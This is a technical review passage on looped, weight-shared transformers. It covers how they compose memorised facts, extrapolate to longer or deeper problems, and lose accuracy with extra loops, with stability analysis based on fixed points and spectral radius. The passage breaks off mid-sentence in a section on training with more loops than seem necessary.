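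An untied transformer with eight layers still had zero accuracy on the held-out 5% after 2 million steps. It did learn to answer new two-hop questions about the familiar facts, but only long after it had fitted its training data. It fitted that data after about 14,000 steps, when it could answer at most 9% of these questions, and it answered nearly all of them after around 50 times as many steps. This long delay between memorising the training data and generalising is known as grokking.

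To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced individual hidden states with states from other questions and recorded which replacements changed the answer. The lower layers looked up the first fact and stored the bridge at the position of the first relation. The upper layers used the bridge and the second relation to look up the answer. This fits the argument that an untied stack may store some facts only in its early layers. Training favours storing a second copy in the upper layers only for facts that appear as the second step of some training question. For the held-out facts, the model still found the bridge, but its upper layers did not contain the fact needed for the second step.

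A different task supports this explanation. When the same kind of untied transformer had to compare two entities, for example to decide which is younger, it did generalise to facts that had never appeared in a comparison. The model can look up both ages at the same time, in the same lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. The untied model therefore struggles specifically with facts that it needs one after another.

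If the missing second copy is the problem, sharing weights should fix it. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4, so the model ran a four-layer block twice. Its width, depth and computation stayed the same, but it had half as many layer weights. It began to answer questions about the held-out facts, though much later in training than questions about familiar ones.

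### The two-hop experiment with one, two, four and eight loops

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* expanded this brief test into a full experiment. Kohli and colleagues used the same sort of world, with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. They trained models on the facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, but held 5% of the facts out of those questions. The tests had 3,000 new two-hop questions about facts used in the training questions and nearly 2,000 about the held-out facts.

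They trained a four-layer block of width 768 with one, two, four or eight loops. With one loop, it is an untied four-layer model. They also trained an untied eight-layer model, which uses as much computation as the four-layer block with two loops.

| Model | Distinct layers | Effective depth | Two-hop questions about held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | 4 | 4 | Fails |
| Untied | 8 | 8 | Stays at zero |
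| Weight-shared, two loops | 4 | 8 | Succeeds, levelling off after about 7,000 epochs |
| Weight-shared, four loops | 4 | 16 | Succeeds, levelling off after about 2,000 epochs |

Comparisons with the two untied models rule out the simplest alternative explanations for the two-loop result. The four-layer model has the same number of weights as the looped model, so having few weights can't explain the generalisation. The eight-layer model has the same depth and does the same amount of computation, so extra depth can't explain it either. The comparison is less complete for four loops because there was no untied 16-layer model. Four loops also took fewer hours of training than two, although each step takes more computation.

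The model with four loops learned in three stages. It memorised the training questions within roughly a hundred epochs. After a long delay, it began to answer new questions about familiar facts. It was nearly perfect on those before it started to answer questions about the held-out facts. The eight-layer untied model went through only the first two stages.

Kohli and colleagues then examined the two-loop model and the eight-layer untied model with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to a hidden state partway through the computation to see which token the model would predict at that point. They checked for the bridge at the position of the first relation and for the answer at the position of the second.

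In the looped model's first stage, the correct answers to training questions appeared without a readable bridge, as expected if the model had memorised them whole. In the second stage, the bridge became readable first and the answer appeared deeper in the computation. In the third stage, the same happened for the held-out facts. In the untied model, the bridge was also readable for the held-out facts, but the answer never appeared. This closely matches Wang's explanation, since the untied model completes the first lookup and fails at the second.

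### Why generalisation takes so long

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by counting how many facts each solution has to store. With the numbers from Kohli's experiment, a model that memorises everything stores 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, a total of 313,600 items. A model that has learned to combine facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Memorising is quicker to learn, so it comes first. But weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights towards smaller values during training, favours the solution that stores less. The model therefore moves slowly from memorising to combining facts, long after its training accuracy has stopped changing.

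Wang and colleagues tested this account on the untied model. If it is right, more two-hop questions per fact should make memorising less efficient and speed up the change. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions about familiar facts before it had finished fitting the training data. Stronger weight decay also sped up the change. Adding entities while keeping the number of questions per fact the same made no difference, because that reduces the efficiency of both solutions equally.

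The same count may explain the looped model's third stage. Using one store of facts for both lookups requires only 40,000 items, half as many as the two-copy solution, so the pressure towards smaller weights could keep changing the model after it has solved familiar questions. An untied model can't make this reduction. This explanation is a conjecture, since Wang's measurements of the delay cover only the untied model.

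### Other ways to succeed and to fail

The storage explanation implies that an untied model should also succeed if training leads it to store the second copy. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) tested this with an eight-layer untied model and a smaller world of 200 entities. The training data included each individual fact a second time, with a placeholder token that moved it to the position where the second step of a two-hop question would be. No new two-hop questions were added. Accuracy on the held-out facts rose from near zero until the model generalised completely.

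So an untied model's architecture allows it to combine facts in new ways, but the model doesn't learn to under ordinary training. The fix failed when Venuto and Venuto copied only the held-out facts to the new position and left out the familiar ones. They suggest that the familiar facts link the new format to the combining rule. Sharing weights provides this link without changing the data, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which facts a model will have to combine.

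But sharing weights isn't always enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a four-layer block with two loops and an untied model with eight layers. Neither ever answered more than 1.2% of the OOD questions correctly. Their experiment was harder than Kohli's in at least two ways. It had only two two-hop questions for each fact used in them, compared with about seven in Kohli's. And the OOD questions came from a separate set of 500 entities, none of which had ever served as a bridge. Kohli's held-out facts were chosen at random, so almost every entity in the test had been a bridge in other questions.

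Zhang and Chen's looped model also did badly on familiar facts, ending at 16% to 25% under the more favourable of two training methods. It never completed the second of Kohli's stages, so it was unlikely to reach the third. It may not have trained for long enough. It processed about 60 million training sentences in total, while Kohli's two-loop model needed roughly 2.2 billion examples to level off. Zhang and Chen note that a looped model can generalise when it trains on many more two-hop questions per fact.

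They argue that the form of the bridge also matters. When a question names Ben, the block receives the name as a token vector and learns to look up facts from it. In the second loop, the block receives "Ben" as part of a hidden state, which may look quite different. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes the same obstacle. Its plain looped model had the bridge available before the second loop and could recall every individual fact within one loop, yet it still combined facts imperfectly.

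Zhang and Chen therefore built a looped model, Baton, that turns its prediction for the bridge back into a token vector between loops. This adds fewer than 3,000 weights. With the same data and number of epochs, two of its three versions reached 98% to 100% on the OOD questions. Sharing weights makes the stored facts available to the second lookup, but the model still has to learn to pass the bridge to that lookup in a form the block can use. A plain looped model can apparently learn this too, but only with much more training.

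### When a stored fact becomes readable

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* measured how early in the forward pass a model retrieves what it knows. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues trained models on short biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 invented people, with details such as birth city and employer. They then fitted a small decoder at each depth and measured how much it could tell about the correct answer:

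M(t) = H₀ − CE(t)

H₀ is the uncertainty of a uniform guess, in bits, and CE(t) is the decoder's average prediction error at depth t. With 200 possible cities, H₀ is 7.64 bits. M is 0 when the decoder does no better than a uniform guess and 7.64 when it always assigns probability 1 to the right city.

The looped models ran an 11-layer block four or eight times. They reached half of their final M after 23% to 65% of their depth, later when they had to store facts about more people. Untied models of the same width and depth reached it after 81% to 88%. Narrower untied models, with roughly as many weights as the looped ones, reached it after 93% to 99%. The final M was similar in almost every case, so the models stored about the same amount of information but retrieved it at different depths.

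When an untied model retrieves a fact late, it has few layers left to use it. But these models only had to recall single facts, so they gained nothing by retrieving them early. The timing also depends on training. When the team trained looped models to give the answer after every loop, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop. But looping doesn't guarantee early retrieval. With 100,000 people, the four-loop model needed 3.8 loops to reach 95% of its final M, which would leave almost no depth for a second lookup.

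The same study tested whether a looped model uses the bridge that researchers can read from it. The team gave ten-hop questions to a six-loop model that Kohli and colleagues had trained on longer chains. Partway through, they replaced the part of the hidden state that identifies the current entity with the same part from another question. When they did this at loops two to five, the model gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 79% to 97% of cases. When they instead replaced a random part of the same size, it gave that answer in only 10% to 21% of cases.

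In another test, the inserted state came from a question that led to the same intermediate entity by a different route, and the model still gave its original answer more than 99.5% of the time. The model evidently treats an intermediate entity the same way however it reached it. A model needs this property to combine facts freely, but the test used only facts that the model had been trained to combine.

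### How far the two-hop results extend

The positive results come mainly from one family of tasks, following relations between invented entities. Kohli and colleagues point out that each entity and relation has its own token, so the model never has to handle ambiguous wording, paraphrase or irrelevant text. The models are also small. There is some evidence that the effect extends to more natural text. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that adding one loop improved out-of-distribution accuracy on both natural-language and symbolic tasks.

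The training objective may be a more serious obstacle. Wang's and Kohli's models learned only from the final answer to each question, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. Zhang and Chen trained Baton both ways. One version scored 98% to 100% on OOD questions when it learned only from answers, but never more than 1% when it learned from every token. In a two-hop question, the token after "Ada's teacher" is another relation, so the model was trained to use the hidden state at that point to predict a relation instead of to identify "Ben".

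A version that computes the bridge in a separate part of the network avoided this conflict. Its OOD accuracy peaked at 78% on average, but then fell in most runs and ended between 14% and 86%. During the decline, the model could still recall both facts, but it was losing the ability to use the second after the first.

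## Can a model trained on shallow problems solve deeper ones by looping longer?

The two-hop experiments kept the number of steps fixed and changed which facts a question combined. A harder test gives the model problems that need more steps than any in training and lets it run more loops to solve them. These problems are usually also longer, so many experiments test length and number of steps together. Inputs can also differ from the training data without being longer or needing more steps, for example when their numbers come from a different distribution.

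### Copying, reversing and adding longer numbers

The Universal Transformer provided the first evidence in 2018. Dehghani and colleagues trained models on strings of 40 decimal digits and tested them on strings of 400. They compared the Universal Transformer with a standard transformer and an LSTM (an older network that reads one symbol at a time), and with published results for the Neural GPU, a recurrent network built from convolutions. Each table cell gives the percentage of correct digits, then the percentage of fully correct answers.

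| Model | Copy | Reverse | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45 / 9 | 66 / 11 | 8 / 0 |
| Standard transformer | 53 / 3 | 13 / 6 | 7 / 0 |
| Universal Transformer | 91 / 35 | 96 / 46 | 34 / 2 |
| Neural GPU | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

The Universal Transformer did far better than the standard transformer but still got most answers wrong. It was trained with random starting positions, which encourage a model to rely on relative position. If the standard transformer was trained without them, they may explain some of the difference.

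Copying and reversing mainly test whether a model can handle longer strings. Each output digit depends on one input digit, which attention can fetch in a single step however long the string is. Addition is a better test of whether a model can carry out successive steps, since a carry can travel through many digits. The Universal Transformer got only 2% of addition answers right.

The Neural GPU's perfect scores relied on a special training curriculum. Dehghani and colleagues showed that a Universal Transformer can imitate a Neural GPU if it runs as many loops as the input has symbols. A Universal Transformer with the right weights could therefore match those scores, but ordinary training didn't produce such weights.

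### One step, repeated as often as the input is long

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), Fan, Du and colleagues made the number of loops depend on the length of the problem. They started from RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) predicts that transformers are likely to generalise to longer inputs if a RASP-L program solves the task. RASP-L programs can't contain loops and can do almost no arithmetic on positions. Nobody knows a RASP-L program for adding numbers or for copying strings with repeated symbols if the model has to write its answer one token at a time.

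Fan and colleagues defined a wider class, n-RASP-L, which allows one loop. For an input of length n, such a program has the form

P = P_pre ∘ (P′)^T(n) ∘ P_post

read from left to right. It prepares the input, repeats the step P′ a total of T(n) times, and tidies up the output. P′ has to be a RASP-L program and is the same for every length. For copying, P′ shifts the whole string one place to the right, and n repetitions move it into the answer positions.

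For binary addition, P′ adds each pair of digits without carrying and moves the carries one place to the left. Adding 11 and 01 (3 + 1) takes three repetitions:

| Repetition | Sums without carrying | Carries, moved left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 011 | 001 |
| 1 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 000 |

The first column then holds the answer, 100 in binary, which is 4. Adding two n-digit numbers takes n + 1 repetitions, and P′ does not depend on n.

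Fan and colleagues trained a block of one to four layers and width 256 to learn such a step. They ran it for n loops on a problem of length n and gave it feedback only on the final answer. Training covered every length up to about 20, so the same block had to finish a seven-digit problem after seven loops and an eight-digit problem after eight. This should push it towards a step that works at any length. The model produced its whole answer at once, used input injection and had no positional encoding.

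The tasks were parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s), copying, binary addition, multiplication, counting the 1s in a string, and listing the distinct symbols in a sequence. On parity, the model stayed nearly perfect beyond 40 digits. On addition and copying, it was almost perfect on problems ten digits longer than any in training, where an untied transformer failed. The untied model had 20 times as many layers as the block (60 layers for addition).

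Sharing weights explains only part of this advantage, and matching the number of loops to the problem's length also seems to matter. A baseline that always ran the shared block 20 times, and wrote its answer one token at a time, beat the untied model on addition, copying and multiplication but did worse than the model with matched loops. Fixing the number of loops also generally lowered accuracy when the model produced its whole answer at once. Input injection helped too, most visibly on addition, counting and listing distinct symbols.

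The closest comparison is an untied model that produced its whole answer at once. But on addition it struggled even with problems of familiar length, so its failure on longer ones may reflect how hard a 60-layer stack is to train.

### What if nobody knows the right number of loops?

Fan's training method needs the number of loops for every example. For addition, this equals the number of digits, but there is no such rule for a word problem or a question about relatives. The method also doesn't cover tasks that need one loop followed by a different one.

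At test time, the model doesn't need to be given the number of loops. Fan and colleagues ran it up to a maximum number of loops and picked the loop at which it was most confident in its answer. This worked well when they averaged confidence over a whole test set of equally long problems. When they chose a loop separately for each problem, it still worked on addition, copying, multiplication and distinct symbols, where the answer stopped changing once it was correct. It worked less well on parity and counting, where the answer kept changing.

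Even with a known loop count, training is unreliable. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained Fan's architecture 32 times on addition and 18 times on each of three other tasks, using lengths below 20. They then tested it on lengths from 20 to 60. Runs that did equally well on familiar lengths could differ greatly on longer ones. On a balanced-brackets task, the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points when the number of loops matched the length.

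They also tried three other ways to set the number of loops in training: always 20, the length plus or minus a random number up to five, or a number that a small learned function picks for each problem. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the longer problems. The first number uses each method's own stopping rule, and the second comes from stopping at the best loop for each problem, which requires knowing the answer.

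| Loops in training | Addition | Brackets | Distinct symbols | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 18 / 34 | 52 / 85 | 24 / 66 | 33 / 62 |
| Equal to length | 14 / 22 | 34 / 67 | 65 / 79 | 44 / 69 |
| Length ± up to 5 | 30 / 31 | 85 / 88 | 69 / 73 | 54 / 56 |
| Learned | 39 / 45 | 93 / 98 | 78 / 83 | 41 / 43 |

These averages include problems three times as long as any in training, so they don't contradict Fan's good results at 30 digits. But when loops matched length exactly, the average run reached 90% on addition only at 20 digits, compared with up to 30 with learned loop counts. Varying the number of loops in training made the models more consistent and less dependent on stopping at the right moment. It didn't always lead to better solutions, since on copying the learned method was consistent but mediocre.

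### Longer chains of memorised facts

In all of these tasks, the number of loops grows with the length of the input. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli and colleagues removed that link by extending their questions about invented entities from two hops to many without telling the model how many loops a question needed. The questions still got longer, because each hop adds a relation to the input, so a 12-hop question has 13 tokens and a 19-hop question has 20.

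This world was smaller than the one in their two-hop experiment, with 200 entities and 10 relations. Each relation linked every entity to exactly one other and no two entities to the same one. In an earlier dataset without this rule, models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to answer 80-hop questions, but they had learned a shortcut. Kohli and colleagues replaced hidden states in a 60-hop question with states from another question and found that the answer depended almost entirely on the last few relations. With one-to-one relations, the last few relations alone can't determine the answer, so a model has to follow the whole chain.

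The model learned 2,000 single facts and started with two-hop questions. Once it answered 95% of new two-hop questions correctly, training added three-hop questions, and so on. If it never reached 95% at some depth, training stopped there. The model looped its four-layer block either a fixed number of times, between one and eight, or a number of times drawn at random for each training batch.

Learning the first few hops took most of the training time. The model with random loop counts needed over 1.3 million training steps to master four hops, then very few more to reach 19. Kohli and colleagues take this as a sign that the hard part is discovering the rule for combining facts. A model that had already mastered 20 hops needed as few as 50 steps of training on only 21-hop questions to exceed 90% accuracy.

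Every model struggled with questions deeper than those it was trained on when it ran the same number of loops as in training. Sharing weights alone therefore did little to help models solve deeper questions, though it had been enough for new two-hop combinations. Running more loops at test time helped, but only for models trained with more than four loops.

Models with more training loops also got further through the curriculum, so they had seen deeper questions. To separate the two effects, Kohli and colleagues trained another set of models on the same questions, with at most 12 hops:

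| Loops in training | Deepest questions, training capped at 12 hops | Deepest questions, full curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 hops | 17 hops (after learning 13) |
| 8 | 19 hops | 24 hops (after learning 16) |
| Random | 19 hops | More than with 8 loops |

With the same training questions, training with two more loops let the model solve questions seven hops deeper than those it had trained on, up from two. Training with random loop counts worked as well here as training with eight fixed loops. It did better only in the full curriculum, where it let the model learn deeper questions first. The eight-loop model learned 16-hop questions, so it covered two hops per loop on average.

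It isn't clear how far this pattern extends. In further tests with random loop counts, Kohli and colleagues raised the maximum number of loops in training from 8 to 12 and 16. This didn't consistently increase the ratio of the deepest level a model could reach to the deepest it had learned, and neither did using larger blocks of six or eight layers.

The results also depend on the model's initial weights. In the main experiments, some of the block's weights started at zero, so each loop initially left the hidden state unchanged. With ordinary random initial weights, training with more loops no longer helped consistently. In five runs of a five-loop model that differed only in random seed, one gained nothing from extra loops, one gained steadily, and three gained to varying degrees but lost accuracy when they looped for longer. As in Kuo's experiments, whether a looped model extrapolates depends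 partly on chance.

### Confidence peaks and then falls

Even the successful models eventually stopped improving with more loops. The one trained with random loop counts stopped getting better on deeper questions after about 15 loops. To see why, Kohli and colleagues measured the correct entity's score minus the highest score of any other entity after each loop. This margin rose and then fell on both easy and hard questions. It peaked lower on questions with more hops, so a smaller drop was enough to make the answer wrong. Training with random loop counts slowed the decline.

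Overthinking is the loss of accuracy from extra loops. Input injection, which helped on Fan's longer inputs, did not fix it here. The next section covers the general causes of overthinking and its remedies.

Kohli and colleagues did find a better rule for when to stop. An existing rule stops when the model's output probabilities barely change from one loop to the next. Here it often stopped too early, because the output could remain almost the same while the model was still unsure. They therefore added a second condition. If p_t is the set of output probabilities after loop t, the model stops when

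KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1)) < 0.01 and H(p_t) < 3

The first quantity measures how much the probabilities have changed, and the second, their entropy, measures how widely they are spread over possible answers. With both conditions, the number of loops followed the number of hops more closely and accuracy improved. The rule picks a good place to stop within the range of loops a model can use, but it can't produce an answer that the model never reaches.

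### More steps without a longer input

In the graph experiment by Yang and colleagues, a block trained on four-vertex paths solved 16-vertex paths by running more loops. This was extrapolation in depth with no change in length. The training graphs contained eight paths and the test graphs two, so both had 32 vertices, but information had to travel five times as far to cross a path in the test graphs.

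Their theory also helps explain why more training loops can let a model solve deeper problems. With more loops, less of each training graph remains unresolved, so training weakens the graph signal less and the block stays accurate over more additional loops. They proved that, for large graphs, a block trained with only just enough loops for paths of length s can solve paths whose length grows almost as fast as s².

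Those guarantees assume that training reaches the best solution, which becomes harder with more loops. In one comparison with equal computation, four training loops gave the best results on harder graphs. With ten times the computation, models trained with four or six loops solved every test graph, while the eight-loop model still hadn't improved on its starting point. Starting close to the ideal weights avoided this problem, but such a model already performs well before training. The models in these experiments are much simpler than a real transformer, so these numbers don't predict how many loops Kohli's models need.

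Looped models can make even larger jumps in depth on nested expressions. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on problems nested 3 to 30 levels deep after training on one or two levels. However, that model received help with the structure of the problem, and on some tasks (discussed in a later section) the accuracy of looped models collapses one level beyond training.

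### The same problem with different inputs

A looped model can also face a new distribution of inputs when the procedure stays the same. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, studied this with a classification task. The prompt contains n examples, each a vector x_i with a label y_i of 1 or −1. A hidden direction θ* determines the labels, and the model has to estimate it from the examples. It can do so by reducing the loss

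L(θ) = (1/n) Σ exp(−y_i⟨θ, x_i⟩)

where ⟨θ, x_i⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. Normalised gradient descent repeatedly moves θ against the gradient of this loss, divided by the loss itself. Working out the gradient gives

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + α Σ s_i y_i x_i, with s_i = exp(−y_i⟨θ_t, x_i⟩) / Σ_j exp(−y_j⟨θ_t, x_j⟩)

where α is the step size. The shares s_i are exactly what a softmax produces, so one attention head can carry out one step. It gives the most weight to the examples that the current θ classifies worst and moves θ towards classifying them correctly.

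Zhang and Cao trained a single attention layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent on Gaussian inputs. They proved that it learns the normalised version instead. They then applied this layer L times in a row and proved that, with high probability, its error is at most of order

log n/(αL) + d log ρ/n

where d is the dimension of the vectors and ρ depends on the size of the problem, the shape of the input distribution and the required certainty. More loops shrink the first term, and only more examples shrink the second. Extra loops do no harm here because each one is another step of a solver that converges, whereas the errors in Yang's model compound.

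The guarantee covers any input distribution with mean zero whose density has a concave logarithm, a broad class that includes Gaussian and Laplace distributions. In experiments, Zhang and Cao drew the test inputs from Gaussian, Laplace and uniform distributions and stretched them by a random matrix. The estimated direction approached the true one as the number of loops grew, almost exactly following normalised gradient descent and beating ordinary gradient descent. This was true even for the uniform inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover because their mean was not zero. The test prompts were also longer than those in the training experiments, with 500 examples instead of 60 to 150.

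This robustness comes from the solver and doesn't depend on sharing, since Zhang and Cao's construction also works when each layer has its own step size. Sharing has the practical advantage that training only has to find one good step, which the model can repeat as often as the problem requires.

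## Why do extra loops sometimes make answers worse?

The effect of extra loops depends on where repeatedly applying the model's block f takes its state. A fixed point is a state x* that f leaves unchanged, so f(x*) = x*. If the state reaches a fixed point that encodes the right answer, further loops do no harm. If it passes through the right answer and keeps changing, accuracy rises and then falls, as confidence did in Kohli's models.

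The rules below show the possibilities using a state that is a single number. The first two, from *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022), use the input only as the starting value. The third starts the state at 0 and uses the input u at every loop.

| Rule | Input 5 | Input 9 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → x + 1 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | Drifts for ever |
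| x → (x + 1)/2 | 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 | 5, 3, 2, 1.5 | Settles at 1 |
| x → (x + u)/2 | 2.5, 3.75, 4.38, 4.69 | 4.5, 6.75, 7.88, 8.44 | Settles at u |

The result of the first rule depends on how many times it runs. The second settles but loses the information in its input, since 5 and 9 both end up at 1. Only the third settles at a value that still depends on the input.

The slope of f at a fixed point determines whether nearby states move toward it or away from it. The second rule has slope ½, so each loop halves the distance to 1. The rule x → 1.1x − 0.1 also has a fixed point at 1, but each loop increases the distance by 10%. Starting from 1.01, x reaches about 2.2 after 50 loops. In a real model the state has thousands of numbers, and a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, replaces the single slope. Its spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, the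 fixed point attracts nearby states, and if ρ is above 1, almost all of them eventually move away.

### Feeding the input back in

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) studied overthinking in looped convolutional networks, which update each cell of a grid from its neighbours. Earlier networks of this kind, trained on 9 × 9 mazes, could solve 13 × 13 ones but failed when they looped for too long.

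One of the team's remedies was input injection, which they called recall. The other, progressive training, runs the block for a random number of loops without training on them, then trains it to reach the answer in a random number of further loops. This discourages the block from learning behaviour that works only at a particular loop, such as the fifth.

Networks trained with input injection, progressive training and at most 30 loops solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. Without progressive training they solved 83%, and without input injection they failed. Networks with both remedies also learned running parity, where the network must output whether the number of 1s so far is odd at each bit. They trained on 32-bit strings and reached 97% accuracy on 512-bit strings. Bansal and colleagues also ran a network on one maze for 50 loops, then switched the input to a different maze while keeping the hidden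 state. With input injection, the network moved away from the old solution and solved the new maze.

Anil and colleagues call a model path independent if, for a given input, it reaches the same final state from any starting state. This requires input injection, because a path-independent model that received its input only at the start would reach the same final state for every input, like the second rule above. To measure path independence, they ran a model on one input, ran it again on the same input but starting from the final state of a different input, and compared the two final states by cosine similarity. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze, even from starting states chosen to make it fail. For a network that scored 0.32, such starting states cut accuracy from 87% to 0%.

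Researchers retrained twelve running-parity networks to test whether path independence causes better generalisation. Starting half the training examples from random noise, or varying the number of loops, increased both path independence and accuracy on longer strings. Penalising path independence lowered both. However, a network can perform well without its state settling on a fixed value. One network whose state ended in a repeating cycle still solved over 99.9% of its mazes.

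These remedies have limits even on mazes. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found that more diverse training data fixed some failures but didn't improve extrapolation.

### When can a loop settle on the right answer?

In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Asher Labovich gives three conditions for a model to loop indefinitely without losing accuracy. Its fixed points must attract nearby states, so that looping can reach them in practice (local attractivity), and they must vary with the input (input-dependence). The weights that satisfy these two conditions should also fill a broad region, because training will rarely find them in a narrow one (geometry).

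Labovich first proves that a looped model without input injection can depend on its input only weakly. Its fixed points solve f(x) = x, which has as many equations as unknowns. Under a mild technical assumption, these equations have only isolated solutions for almost all weights, just as a curve normally crosses the line y = x at separate points. The fixed points are the same for every input, so the input can only determine which one the model reaches. The rule x → x is an exception because it preserves every input, but it stops doing so if its slope changes to 0.99 or 1.01.

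Even choosing between fixed points is hard to learn. The effect of the input on the state after T loops is the product of the slopes at each loop. With a slope of ½ at every loop, 30 loops leave about a billionth of the original effect, so training gets almost no signal about which fixed point the input should lead to. But the theorem concerns the states a model settles into, so a model without input injection may still work well if it always stops after the same number of loops.

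With input injection, the fixed point can vary smoothly with the input u:

dx*/du = (I − ∂f/∂x)^(−1) ∂f/∂u, if ρ(∂f/∂x) < 1

In the third rule above, both derivatives are ½, so this gives (1 − ½)^(−1) × ½ = 1. Raising the input by 1 raises the final value by 1.

Where the input enters the loop affects how easily training finds such fixed points. Most models mix the input into the hidden state. Labovich also tried mixing it only into the update that the block adds to the state. In a one-dimensional version, let g be the slope of the mixing step and h the slope of the block's update. The whole loop then has slope (1 + h)g in the usual design and 1 + hg in the alternative. If g is ½, the usual design is stable for h between −3 and 1, and the alternative for h between −4 and 0. A block that adds nothing (h = 0) is therefore well inside the stable range in the usual design but on its edge in the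 alternative.

Outer normalisation makes both designs easier to stabilise. It rescales the hidden state at the end of each loop. Its slopes multiply those of the block, so it can bring ρ below 1. In the one-layer sudoku models that used it, ρ was between 0.89 and 0.96 at the fixed points they reached. Leaving the normalisation out of the calculation raised ρ to between 4 and 39.

Labovich trained one-layer models of width 256 on three tasks, with up to 30 loops and progressive training, and tested them with 500 loops. The test problems were harder than the training problems: 512-bit strings instead of 32-bit ones, sudokus that need more backtracking, and chess puzzles with higher ratings. The table gives the percentage solved by the best setting of each type, averaged over ten runs.

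| Model | Running parity | Sudoku | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, no input injection | 0.0 | 8.5 | 17.2 |
| Looped, input injection | 95.6 | 21.3 | 36.8 |
| Looped, input injection and outer normalisation | 99.9 | 34.7 | 41.3 |
| Untied, 15 layers | – | 0.2 | 40.5 |

The ordering of the looped models fits the theory. Running parity is the only task whose input size changes, so fixed points learned at 32 bits are of little use at 512, which may explain the score of zero without input injection. (Labovich left the untied model out of this test because its narrow attention window couldn't cover the string.)

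The comparison with untied models is less clear. On chess, the untied model did about as well as the best looped one, but with roughly ten times as many weights. On sudoku, it solved under 4% of even the easier puzzles, compared with 58% for the best looped model, so its failure on hard puzzles isn't specific to unfamiliar problems.

Labovich regards the three conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The sudoku measurements suggest that convergence is a poor predictor of accuracy. In a check on five puzzles per model, the model with the best accuracy on hard puzzles (37%) converged on only two, while another converged on four but solved no hard puzzles.

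### Settled answers can be wrong, and right answers can fade

A loop can also settle on a wrong answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examines the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small looped model that solves puzzles. One puzzle can have several fixed points, which are states that further loops leave unchanged, and some of them are wrong solutions. The model usually stays at the first one it reaches.

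Recent papers disagree about whether the loop should aim for a fixed point. *Solve the Loop* (2026) explicitly trains the loop to find one, and its states collapse onto a single point within 16 iterations. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) observes that the states of many models stay within bounds but never settle. It therefore bases predictions on a distribution of states that the loop leaves unchanged, even though each individual state keeps moving.

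When accuracy falls with extra loops, the model may have lost an answer it had already computed. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task with known intermediate steps. The prompt gives the rules of a small machine with four to eight states, followed by a list of up to 32 symbols. After each symbol, the model has to give the machine's new state and output. A two-layer block runs one loop per symbol, with input injection.

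Models trained only on the last answer solved every 32-symbol problem at loop 32, but 60.8% at loop 33 and 22.3% at loop 64. Input injection alone therefore didn't make them keep their answers.

Zhou and colleagues largely fixed this with a small change in training. They asked for the answer at one random position in each example, rather than always the last answer. The tenth answer first appears at loop 10, so asking for it at loop 32 requires the model to keep it for 22 loops. With this change, accuracy at loop 64 was 99.8%. Varying the number of loops during training also helped. Models trained with exactly four extra loops scored 30.0% at loop 64, while those trained with a random number from zero to eight scored 85.6%.

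Progressive training did not help here. Only one of three runs learned the task, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 27% by loop 96. A control that used the same random loop counts but also learned from the early loops succeeded in all three runs and scored 97.9% at loop 64. The benefit Bansal's team found may therefore have come from varying the number of loops, although their networks and tasks were different.

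A position's answer can be readable from its state before other positions can use it. In models that retained their answers well, Zhou and colleagues froze each position's state at the loop where its answer first appeared, while the other positions continued. Accuracy on the final answer dropped from 100% to about 4%. Freezing each position four loops later did no harm. The Universal Transformer's halting mechanism also freezes positions individually, so a position that halts as soon as its own answer is right can spoil the answers of positions that depend on it.

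Outside such synthetic tasks, the decline can be slight. The looped decision model in *SanSi* (2026) scored 72.0% after 8 loops, the most it ran in training, and 70.1% after 16. Between loops 8 and 16, it changed 5.1% of its answers from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right. The language model in *dLoop* (2026) trained with up to three extra loops and stayed at about 78% on school maths problems when it ran four or five.

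### Training with more loops than seem necessary

Training with more loops can improve accuracy on unfamiliar problems even after accuracy on familiar ones has stopped improving. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on the four-hop version of the p-hop task, in which a model jumps back through a string of letters. The positions visited added up to an even number in every training example and to an odd number in the out-of-distribution test. Averaged over eight runs, accuracy on new even examples was close to 100% with about two loops, but accuracy on odd ones kept rising until about 44 loops.

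Xue and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that repetition rules out some wrong solutions. Suppose the task is to learn a cycle 0 → 1 → 2 → 0, and training shows where 0 and 1 go but not 2. A lookup table used once can send 2 anywhere. If the model has to use the same table four times in a row, only the correct solution fits:

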